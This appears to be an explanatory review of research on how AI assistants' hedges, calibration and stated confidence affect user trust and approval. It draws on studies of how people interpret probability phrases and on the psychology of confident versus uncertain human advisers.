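# Whether AI answers that express uncertainty lose user approval

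## What counts as a hedge and what counts as losing approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions in fluent prose, and some of their answers are wrong. A hedge is any wording that signals that an answer may be wrong, from "probably" to "I'm not sure, but...". Hedges can help users decide which answers to check, but they may also make users like the assistant less. If they do, a company that fears losing customers to a more confident rival has a reason to train its assistant not to hedge. How much approval hedging loses, and whether it loses any outside the laboratory, depends on the kind of hedge and the kind of loss.

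In July 2023, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked Microsoft's Copilot whether the allergy drug Benadryl contains more antihistamine than the nasal medicine Rhinocort, and got a flat "No". The right answer is yes, because Benadryl contains an antihistamine and Rhinocort a steroid, as the rest of Copilot's reply explained. For an experiment, the researchers wrote a hedged version that opened with "I'm not certain, but it seems to me". An assistant could also attach a number ("I'm 60% sure that it doesn't") or abstain, meaning decline to answer ("I don't know"). Only abstaining avoids giving the user the wrong claim. The other three answers give it with different levels of stated confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds or says it is, regardless of how likely it is to be right.

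### The forms a hedge can take

"I'm not certain, but..." is a first-person hedge, which presents the doubt as the speaker's own. Kim and colleagues also wrote an impersonal version, "There is uncertainty, but it seems like", which presents the doubt as part of the subject matter. Their participants attributed the first-person wording to the system's own limits more often than the impersonal wording.

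A single word can also be a hedge. "Might", "probably" and "unlikely" all lower stated confidence without mentioning the speaker. Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, drew up an early typology for language models that separates weakeners from strengtheners and has separate classes for personal pronouns and for phrases that attribute a claim to a source. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) includes reporting verbs in its list of hedging language, as in "Smith claims that", even though such a phrase doesn't mention doubt.

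Numbers can also be vague, as ranges or round figures. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, accepts "100-150 species" as an estimate of ice-age extinctions and rejects "127" (OpenAI, 2025). *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) points out that listeners take round figures as approximate and other figures as precise, so "50" is a mild hedge while "52" is not. By default, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty in ordinary words and leave percentages for users who ask for them.

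Some hedges, such as "if my sources are correct", concern the evidence behind an answer. In *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) call this indirect uncertainty and distinguish it from direct uncertainty about the fact or number itself. A blanket disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help users decide which answers to check. Kim and colleagues warned everyone who saw the AI's answers, including those who saw no hedges, that the system's responses might be inaccurate. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of adding hedges when users also see a disclaimer, as they do in some AI products.

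Unlike other hedges, abstention withholds the answer. OpenAI's rule is that a model should say "I don't know" when it has no leading guess, and "I think" when its leading guess has a decent chance of being wrong.

Even a single model may express uncertainty in one of these forms but not in another. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles such as this one: a pencil is in the red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white one; is it in the blue one? The evidence doesn't settle the answer. In such cases, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it could answer with a word like "might", 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. The researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, and larger models may do better.

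### Calibration

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Suppose an assistant answers ten questions, states 90% confidence each time, and gets six right. The gap between the 90% stated and the 60% achieved is 30 percentage points. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) call this kind of gap the calibration error in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* Ten answers make a small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the gap, since a system that was right 90% of the time would get six or fewer right in only about one of every 80 sets of ten questions.

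Relabeling all ten answers "60%" would reduce the calibration error to zero, but the user still couldn't tell which four are wrong. Suppose the assistant instead states 80% confidence in five of the answers, four of which are right, and 40% in the other five, two of which are right. It is still perfectly calibrated, and the user now knows to check the 40% answers first. These labels improve discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing, when every answer has the same label, and 17/24, or about 0.71, with the 80% and 40% labels.

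In real systems, too, calibration can improve without discrimination improving. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model has to pick it out of 24. The model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, had internal probabilities averaging 97% for its choices, but only 53% of them were right. A standard rescaling lowered the average confidence to 53% and the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.16. Discrimination barely changed, going from 0.64 to 0.62. A product team that fixed only the calibration would have an assistant that expressed less confidence overall but was hardly better at hedging on the answers it got wrong.

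### Honest, misplaced and defensive hedges

The same hedge can be useful in one answer and a nuisance in another. OpenAI's spec illustrates this with the MD5 hash, a long string of characters that a program computes from a piece of text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web and a model can recall it, so putting "If I remember correctly" before the correct string is a minor fault. The hash of "gremlin" isn't widely published, so the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool that can compute the string. The spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer, so by this ranking a hedge makes a right answer worse and a wrong answer better.

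A hedge can also be honest but badly placed. Poelitz and colleagues tried a rule that added a hedge whenever the model's belief was spread widely over several pieces. These hedges accurately reflected the model's uncertainty, but on the moves the researchers showed to people, the model's confidence separated right choices from wrong ones no better than chance.

Other hedges have little to do with how likely an answer is to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues note that people also hedge to be polite and to limit how far others can hold them to account. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses the term "epistemic cowardice" for deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate someone. OpenAI's spec gives a milder example, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The model should give the reported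 reasons and add that neither company has confirmed them. Replying that it is hard to say and all speculation breaks the rules. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants guessed that the system hedged to avoid responsibility for being wrong. People who mark down this kind of hedge may be reacting to evasion, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would treat an honest "I'm not sure".

### What users can withhold

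Researchers and companies can measure at least eight things as "approval", from a user's opinion of one answer to months of behaviour.

| Outcome | What is on record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | A rating of how likely this answer is to be right | Whether the assistant itself loses standing |
| Trust belief | Ratings of the assistant as able, honest and well-meaning | Whether the person wants to use it |
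| Trust intention | Ratings of willingness to rely on it | Whether the person does so |
| Satisfaction | A rating of the answer or the conversation | Whether unhappy users leave |
| Agreement | Whether the person's final decision matches the answer | Whether agreeing was wise |
| Choice | Which of two assistants the person picks | Whether the preference lasts |
| Payment | Money spent on the assistant | How long the person stays |
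| Continued use | Return visits and renewals | Why people stay or go |

A fall in perceived accuracy or agreement doesn't necessarily harm anyone. A user who doubts a wrong answer avoids overreliance (accepting wrong answers), while a user whom a hedge leads to reject a right one shows underreliance. In both cases, the user may or may not think less of the assistant. The term "approval penalty" is best kept for cases where a hedge, with the content otherwise the same, lowers users' ratings, their willingness to use the assistant or their likelihood of choosing it.

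A hedge can change one outcome without changing another, so each needs to be measured separately. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person hedges lowered trust intention but left trust belief about the same. This may be partly because the questionnaire's six belief statements cover competence, honesty and good intentions. Their average can hold steady if competence scores fall while honesty scores rise, which is roughly how the individual items moved. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on relations within an answer made people check outside sources less but did not make them agree with the AI more. A similar pattern appeared before chatbots, in a 2020 article by van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and Spiegelhalter. According to AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the article, putting a numerical margin on a figure lowered the public's confidence in the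 figure but not their trust in its source.

### The advice experiment

Most of the evidence on AI hedging comes from one design, the judge-advisor paradigm, in which a person receives advice on a question and then makes the final decision. In a typical example by Kim and colleagues, 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. One group saw unhedged answers from a fictional AI search engine, one saw first-person hedges on half of the answers, one saw impersonal hedges on half, and one had no AI. After each question, participants rated their confidence in the AI's answer, gave their own answer, and named the sources they had used.

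People in the group without AI reached the system's answer 58% of the time without seeing it, so agreement measures reliance only when compared with that baseline. Other experiments ask for a first answer before showing the advice, then compute the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Someone who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of one half. Kim and colleagues did not ask for a first answer because they had picked questions that most people could not answer unaided.

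Adding a hedge without changing an answer's content is hard. In this experiment the hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", so on some questions readers of the hedged version had to work out the verdict from the details that followed. They may have been reacting partly to a less direct answer.

The other big design choice is where to put the hedges. Kim and colleagues placed theirs at random, on right and wrong answers alike. This isolates the effect of the wording, because hedged answers are then no worse on average than unhedged ones. It also makes the hedges uninformative, so a participant who doubts every hedged answer rejects as many right ones as wrong ones, and gains only by finding something better elsewhere. In one condition, Poelitz and colleagues hedged only moves they knew to be wrong, and about half of those. No product can do that, since it requires knowing the right answer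 in advance. The condition suggests what well-placed hedges could achieve. Real assistants hedge according to an imperfect internal signal, so they should usually fall somewhere between these two designs. Participants in the Poelitz study judged recordings and reported what they would do next, so the study measured intended actions.

### What would show a commercial penalty

None of this is evidence about products on the market. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how design affects trust in AI, published between January 2023 and June 2025. Twenty-four measured trust only by asking people about it, and two relied on behaviour alone. Three examined expressed confidence, and all three used simulated systems.

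To show that hedging loses a company business, a study would have to compare the same answers with and without hedges. Ordinary usage logs can't provide this comparison. Assistants presumably hedge more on hard questions, where they are also wrong more often, so hedged answers could get bad ratings for their errors alone. The users would also need real alternatives, which a participant paid to sit through eight questions doesn't have. They would need to use the assistant for their own purposes over weeks or months, long enough to find out which answers were right and revise their first impression. The study would also have to measure revenue or retention, since people can complain about a product and keep paying for it.

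In practice this means a field experiment in which a company randomly assigns whole accounts to a hedging or a non-hedging version of one model and then counts renewals. If 90% of subscribers normally renew each month and hedging cut that to 89%, the company would need about 15,000 accounts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The groups in Kim and colleagues' study had between 92 and 114 people each.

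## How people read uncertainty phrases from people and from AI

A verbal hedge can guide users only if they turn it into a rough sense of how likely the answer is to be right. People interpret the same hedge differently, and writers may not notice. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent recalls that in March 1951 US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Kent, who had helped to produce the estimate, took this to mean odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but State Department planners had read it as much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording for their odds, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

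### The numbers people attach to words

David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, reports a survey of the same problem. It asked 240 intelligence analysts to give each of 41 expressions a chance from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, and 63 policy officers answered a simpler version. These are the analysts' answers for four of the expressions, with the wider range that Wark marked on a graph of the responses:

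| Phrase | Most common answer | Share within 10 points of it | Wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 75–99 |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 50–90 |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 10–80 |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% | 25–95 |

Wark counted a phrase as having an agreed meaning if at least 70% of people chose a number within ten points of the most common one. "Probably" and "likely" passed easily. "Possibly" failed, as did "believe" (55% of analysts were within ten points of 70), "could" (60% were near 50) and "might" (66% were near 50), which also appear in AI answers. The answers of 50 for "possibly" also covered different meanings, because when people marked a range, Wark recorded its midpoint. Someone who took the word to mean anything from 10% to 90% was counted the same as someone who took it to mean 50%.

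Official definitions don't fully prevent people from misreading uncertainty phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. In 2014 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that members of the public in 24 countries read the panel's phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase narrowed the gap.

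In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested 94 native English speakers in the United States. Each read sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and estimated the probability Maria had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers picked topics on which readers would have no opinion. More confident phrases got higher numbers, but two people gave the same number to the same phrase only about 18% of the time. Someone who always gave the most common number for each phrase would have matched only 28% of the others.

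However, an exact match on a 21-step scale is a strict test. By a looser measure, a typical participant's reading of a phrase was about nine points from the group's average. That figure covers 14 phrases, including some whose meanings people largely agree on, such as "almost certain". Wark's results suggest that the gap is wider for words like "possible".

Belem and colleagues gave the same task to ten language models, and seven came closer to the usual human reading than individual people did. The models did worse when they could judge a statement for themselves. The six best gave the same phrase a number seven points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true, a much bigger difference than people showed. This could matter when an assistant passes on somebody else's hedge. The researchers gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a claim "probable" and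 asked for headlines. ChatGPT used "conclude" in the headline about human-caused climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" in the one linking vaccines to autism. Readers may welcome the extra caution about vaccines, but they can't tell from the headline how sure the scientists were.

### One phrase, two readers

Suppose two people ask an assistant whether a museum opens on Mondays, and it replies, "It's possible that it's open." Ana reads this as a 40% chance and Ben as 75%, both within Wark's range for "possibly". Calling the museum takes ten minutes, and a wasted trip takes thirty. For someone who thinks the museum is open with probability *p*, setting off without calling wastes (1 − *p*) × 30 minutes on average, so calling first saves time only if *p* is below about 67%. Ana would waste 18 minutes on average by not calling, so she calls, while Ben would waste only 7.5 and sets off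 at once.

Suppose the assistant is right 60% of the time when it uses this phrase. Setting off without calling then wastes 12 minutes on average, two more than calling, so Ben made the worse choice because of how he read one word. If the assistant had said "about 60%" and both had taken the number at face value, both would have called.

The phrase could lose the assistant some approval with both Ana and Ben, for opposite reasons. Ana asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to make a phone call, then had to make one anyway. Ben may find the door locked and feel misled, even though the assistant hedged.

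### What models know and what users think they know

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with an AI model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers compared the participants' estimates with each model's internal confidence, meaning the probability that the model's calculations gave to its answer, which participants never saw.

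In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The users were much worse than the models' internal confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Discrimination: internal confidence | Discrimination: users, default answers | Discrimination: users, matched wording | Calibration error: internal confidence | Calibration error: users, default answers | Calibration error: users, matched wording |
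|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Users' calibration on the multiple-choice questions was poor mainly because they overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions probably contributed. To cover all levels of internal confidence, the researchers included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so people who expected its usual accuracy would have overestimated its performance. But the choice of questions can't explain why users were so bad at telling which answers were wrong.

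In the second experiment, another 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". For all three models, each step down in stated confidence lowered their estimates of how likely the answer was to be right. Users evidently notice a hedge when it is explicit and comes first.

The answers also came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for long answers, 34 for short ones, and nine for the shortest, which contained only the hedge and the answer. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference too small to be evidence of an effect. A long explanation may therefore offset some of the doubt an assistant expresses.

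The reasons given with "I am not sure" contributed to some of its effect. The researchers had told the models to explain their uncertainty, so most readers saw both. In one published example, about two carts that collide, GPT-3.5 first expressed doubt about its correct answer, then gave a wrong one. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain no reasons.

The columns for matched wording estimate what would happen if a model said "I am not sure" only when its internal confidence was low. The researchers calculated these estimates from the second experiment, using only the responses where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence up to 65%, "sure" to confidence above 75%, and "somewhat sure" to the range in between. They chose these cut-offs because the same data gave the best results with them, which makes the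 improvement look bigger than it would be with new users. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, discrimination for GPT-3.5 was 0.65 and calibration error was 0.20, both still better than with default answers.

Matched wording helped participants recognize doubtful AI answers more often, but it didn't raise their own scores on the multiple-choice questions. They rarely knew what to answer instead. When they overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

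### Hedges that readers miss

People may not notice a milder hedge. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people, mostly from Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, 15 chatbot answers about health problems such as chest pain and heartburn. Eight answers were worded confidently and seven tentatively. People rated whether the chatbot sounded confident on a scale from 1 to 7, giving the confident answers an average of 4.9 and the tentative ones 5.0.

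Their ratings followed accuracy instead. The ten answers that Denecke and Gabarron had judged accurate averaged 5.4 for sounding confident, and the five inaccurate ones averaged 4.0. Within each group, the wording made a difference of about 0.1 or less. People may have been rating how far they believed the chatbot rather than how confident it sounded.

The hedges were also weak. One of the tentative answers began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" and then recommended rest and water, which sounds more like reassurance than doubt. Denecke and Gabarron didn't check in advance whether readers could notice the difference in tone. They showed everyone the answers in the same order and didn't vary tone, accuracy and disclaimers independently. The study suggests that users can overlook a "probably" inside clear advice, which doesn't contradict Steyvers and colleagues' finding that an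 opening "I am not sure" makes people doubt an answer.

Seven of the 15 answers carried a disclaimer, such as a statement that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. The share of people who said they would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for these answers and from 41% to about 88% for the other eight. Because the ranges overlap so much and the disclaimers differed in wording and strength, the study can't show that disclaimers made people more careful.

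### The same hedge in another language

Readers of some languages expect more hedging than readers of others. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied this in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and gave each person 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, participants saw only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer.

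When the AI opened with a strongly confident phrase, people relied on it 79% of the time in Japanese, 66% in English, 62% in German and 55% in French. The French figure may reflect the participants more than the language, since French bilinguals treated French and English phrases much alike. The Japanese result is better evidence of a language difference, because the same people relied more on Japanese phrases than on English ones at every level of confidence, including when the AI hedged. Earlier linguistic research found that Japanese speakers routinely use phrases like "I think" and "maybe", so Japanese readers may not take them as signs of doubt.

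GPT-4o also hedges more in Japanese than in English. When Rathi and colleagues prompted it to say how sure it was, 59% of its phrases in Japanese expressed weak certainty, while nearly all of its English phrases expressed moderate or strong certainty. Japanese users therefore see more hedges but give each one less weight. The researchers estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people rely on a confident phrase by how often GPT-4o is wrong when it uses one, which gave 11.7% for Japanese and 7.5% for English. Both figures apply only to confidently worded answers, which are less common in Japanese, so they don't establish that Japanese users accept more wrong answers overall.

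People also tend to rely more on a plain "The answer is..." than on an emphatic phrase such as "I'm 100% sure". Readers therefore treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one.

### Whether a model's wording matches its confidence

Even a careful reader learns little from a hedge if the model uses it haphazardly. In Rathi and colleagues' tests across five languages, GPT-4o was wrong in an average of 15% of the answers it worded with strong certainty. Two of Meta's Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of such answers, and were about equally accurate whether they expressed weak, moderate or strong certainty.

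A model could still be useful if it used uncertainty phrases in its own way, but consistently. In 2005 the psychologists Mandeep Dhami and Thomas Wallsten worked on ways to translate one person's probability phrases into another's. Users might likewise learn that one assistant's "perhaps" means 80%, as long as it always does. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this kind of consistency on 11 sets of questions.

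They estimated a model's confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how many of the new replies contradicted the original. If two in ten did, the confidence was 80%. For each uncertainty phrase, they averaged this number over all the sentences in which the model had used it. A model that repeats the same mistake every time will be rated as confident, so this method tests whether the wording matches the model's confidence, not its accuracy.

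Within one set of questions, the average confidence associated with a phrase predicted the model's confidence with a typical error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. On a different set, the error was 12 to 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. A user who had learned how much confidence "likely" indicates in GPT-5's answers on one subject could misjudge it badly on another.

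The phrases also had very similar meanings. For GPT-5, the standard deviation of the phrases' average confidence was only 16% of the mean, so if the mean was 80%, most phrases would lie between about 67% and 93%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was just 8% of the mean. That model was among the steadiest across tasks, with an error of 12 points, but its phrases are easy to translate partly because they nearly all mean the same thing.

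Most models seemed to rank their phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that similarity came from counting sentences with no hedge as a "phrase". Without those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks, where 1 means an identical order, fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Users of models like these can probably learn more from whether the model hedges than from which hedge it uses.

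Models have trouble choosing uncertainty phrases even when they don't have to assess their own confidence. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, sets of 100 probabilities from a simulated forecasting system. The models had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. They usually picked the same phrase when shown the same numbers again, but they didn't reliably pick stronger phrases for higher numbers. Giving them summary figures, so they had no statistics to work out, didn't fix this.

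Models performed worst on the certainty of the forecast, but that task was partly artificial. Even the least certain forecasts had a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points, so a person might reasonably call all of them "highly certain", but the scoring penalized models that left some of the seven phrases unused.

### Treating a phrase as a range of readings

Kent's remedy for the confusion of 1951 was a chart that tied words to odds. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", thought such definitions gave language a false precision. Kent disagreed but accepted their point that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

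Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead include disagreement among readers in the definition. Their lexicon gives each hedge a distribution of perceived confidence, described by α and β. The average reading is α/(α + β), and a larger total α + β means readers agree more closely. A phrase with α = 6 and β = 4 has an average reading of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 points. A phrase with α = 60 and β = 40 has the same average but a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The second phrase is better for conveying 60% confidence, because fewer readers will take it to mean 40% or 75%.

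Yeh and colleagues use the lexicon to rewrite AI answers. Their system estimates how confident an answer sounds and corrects that estimate using the model's record of right and wrong answers. It then looks up hedges with a similar distribution and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. Across five models and three sets of questions, the method improved calibration by up to 58%.

The ratings in the lexicon, however, came from language models, not people. Belem and colleagues had found that models' readings of a phrase vary much less than people's, so the lexicon probably makes hedges look clearer than they are to human users.

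## Why confident human advisers are preferred, and when uncertain advice is not punished

A reader who notices a hedge learns something about the answer and may also judge whoever gave it. Psychologists were studying how people judge human advisers in this way long before ChatGPT. They found that people tend to prefer advisers who sound sure, but also accept uncertain advice if the adviser sounds sure about how uncertain things are.

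### When confidence is good evidence

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge or skill. It makes sense wherever knowledgeable people do sound surer. *How Hedges Impact Persuasion* (Oba and Berger, 2022) describes the anthropologist William O'Barr's study of more than 150 hours of courtroom testimony. Defendants and ordinary witnesses used more hedges, such as "I think" and "might", than judges and expert witnesses. The groups differed in status as well as knowledge, but a listener used to this pattern would expect experts to hedge less.

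Suppose half of all advisers are experts, who are right 90% of the time, and half are novices, who are right 60% of the time. Experts sound sure in 80% of their answers and novices in 20%. Assume for simplicity that each adviser is equally accurate whether or not they sound sure. Before an adviser speaks, the listener should expect a right answer 75% of the time.

In this example, half of the advisers are experts. Experts sound sure 80% of the time and are right 90% of the time, while non-experts sound sure 20% of the time and are right 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an adviser who sounds sure has an 80% chance of being an expert, so the chance that the answer is right is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%. An adviser who hedges has only a 20% chance of being an expert and a 66% chance of being right, so the listener is right to prefer the confident adviser.

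But sounding sure costs nothing. If novices notice that confident advisers get hired, they can start to sound sure more often without learning anything:

| How often novices sound sure | Chance a sure answer is right | Chance a hedged answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 84% | 66% |
| 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 100% | 73% | 90% |

In the second row, confident answers are no more likely to be right than hedged ones, so a listener who still trusts confidence overestimates the accuracy of confident answers by nine percentage points. The two Llama models described earlier resemble this case because they were about equally accurate at every level of stated confidence. In the third row, only experts hedge, so hedging is a better sign than confidence.

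### The overconfident stock adviser

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Both advisers estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise, but one was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser. In its announcement of the research, Wake Forest University (2001), where Stone worked, reported that two thirds of the students in a version with 24 stocks said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

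Suppose two advisers expect all 24 stocks to rise, and 17 do. Both made 17 right calls, but an adviser who gave each stock a 70% chance was almost perfectly calibrated, while one who gave each a 95% chance was overconfident by 24 points. In Price and Stone's second and third experiments, students thought the more confident adviser knew more. In the third, confidence also raised their estimate of how many calls the adviser had got right. Stone said that people make this mistake even when the confident adviser has no better record. A confident adviser may therefore benefit both from the tone and from seeming to have a better record. Overconfidence can backfire, however, in experiments that make advisers' errors easier to spot.

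Both advisers gave percentages, so the experiments compared a confident percentage with a cautious one. They didn't test advisers who admitted to being unsure or made unqualified predictions.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain games

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice. In 11 studies, 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. They rated the advice in nine of the studies and chose between advisers in the other two. The topics were stocks, sports and weather, according to LSJ's *Confident advisers valued over certain ones*.

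In the first six studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. The advice was always good, because it came from betting markets. The researchers told participants that each piece came from a different person, so no adviser could build up a reputation. Some advisers opened with "I am not sure". Separately, the researchers varied whether the advice was a flat prediction, a probability or a range. Participants rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the adviser seemed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020).

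The table combines that account with the extracts from the article in *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who makes population projections:

| Wording | Rating compared with advice that lacked it |
|---|---|
| "I am not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" | Lower |
| "The Cubs will probably win" | Lower |
| "I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win" | About the same |
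| "The Cubs are more likely to win" | No lower |
| A range of total points, such as 197 to 217 | No lower |
| "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" | Higher |
| "I am very confident that..." | Higher |

Participants were also no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice when they made their own forecasts.

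In the last two studies, people chose between two advisers. When one made flat predictions and the other gave approximate chances, more than four in five chose the adviser who gave chances, whether that adviser came first (83.8%) or second (82.4%). People also preferred advisers who said an outcome was "more likely" to those who made flat predictions. These direct choices are stronger evidence of a preference for uncertainty than ratings would be, but this was still a single choice between strangers in a survey, and the participants weren't paying for the advice.

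These results are consistent with Price and Stone's. People may prefer a 90% forecast to a 60% one and still prefer either to a flat "will win". In the seventh study, run in a laboratory, people's preference for uncertain advice over certain advice was stronger when the stated probability was higher.

That last preference looks odd, since a flat prediction sounds 100% certain. The blog post suggests that advisers who claim to know the future lack credibility. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found evidence that this depends on the listener. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident forecasters as more expert. Price and Stone's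 third experiment had suggested instead that people who enjoy hard thinking were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The results may differ because enjoying hard thinking isn't the same as catching one's own mistakes.

The result for "probably" is harder to explain. Most of the intelligence analysts in Wark's survey took the word to mean about 75%, so it should have sounded more encouraging than "57%". People may assume that an adviser who gives a number has worked something out, while one who says "probably" could be guessing, but that doesn't explain why "more likely" didn't do badly too.

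### Adding a range to a best guess

People can rate an adviser highly and still ignore the advice. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured whether people used the advice they got. Across 12 studies, 17,615 participants made their own numerical predictions and then saw the best guess of a statistical model or a human adviser. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true answer with a stated probability. For example, the model's best guess for a football game might be 45 total points, with a 75% chance of between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's for a cash bonus.

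In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it included an interval, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. The effect was small. In the largest study, with 3,842 participants, people chose the model's guess 33.1% of the time when it came with an interval and 30.4% of the time when it didn't. When people predicted US deaths from COVID-19, an interval raised the average weight of advice from 0.48 to 0.52. Most people kept their own sports predictions with or without an interval, even though the model was usually closer.

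People may follow advice that comes with an interval because the interval makes the adviser seem more accurate. In the last study, participants rated the accuracy of each of the adviser's guesses on a nine-point scale. The same guesses received an average rating of 5.37 without an interval, 5.67 with a 75% interval and 5.77 with a 95% interval.

People can also use an interval to see when their own guess is far off. In the last study, among people whose guess lay outside the 95% interval, the share choosing the adviser's guess rose from 36% to 46% when the interval was shown. Among people whose guess lay inside it, the share fell from 32% to 28%, a drop that could be due to chance. In the COVID-19 study, people whose guess lay inside the interval gave the advice significantly less weight if they could see the interval. Seeing a range that includes their own guess can therefore make users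 less likely to adopt the adviser's guess, without making the adviser look worse.

The intervals in the last study were also too narrow. The adviser's guesses were either exactly right or off by 5 or 11, equally often too high and too low. The 95% intervals extended at most 10 on either side of the guess, so they missed the true answer whenever the guess was off by 11. If the five kinds of guess were equally common, the intervals contained the true answer only about 60% of the time. Participants got no feedback, so they rewarded the adviser for stating uncertainty without knowing whether the intervals were accurate.

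### Hedges that persuade

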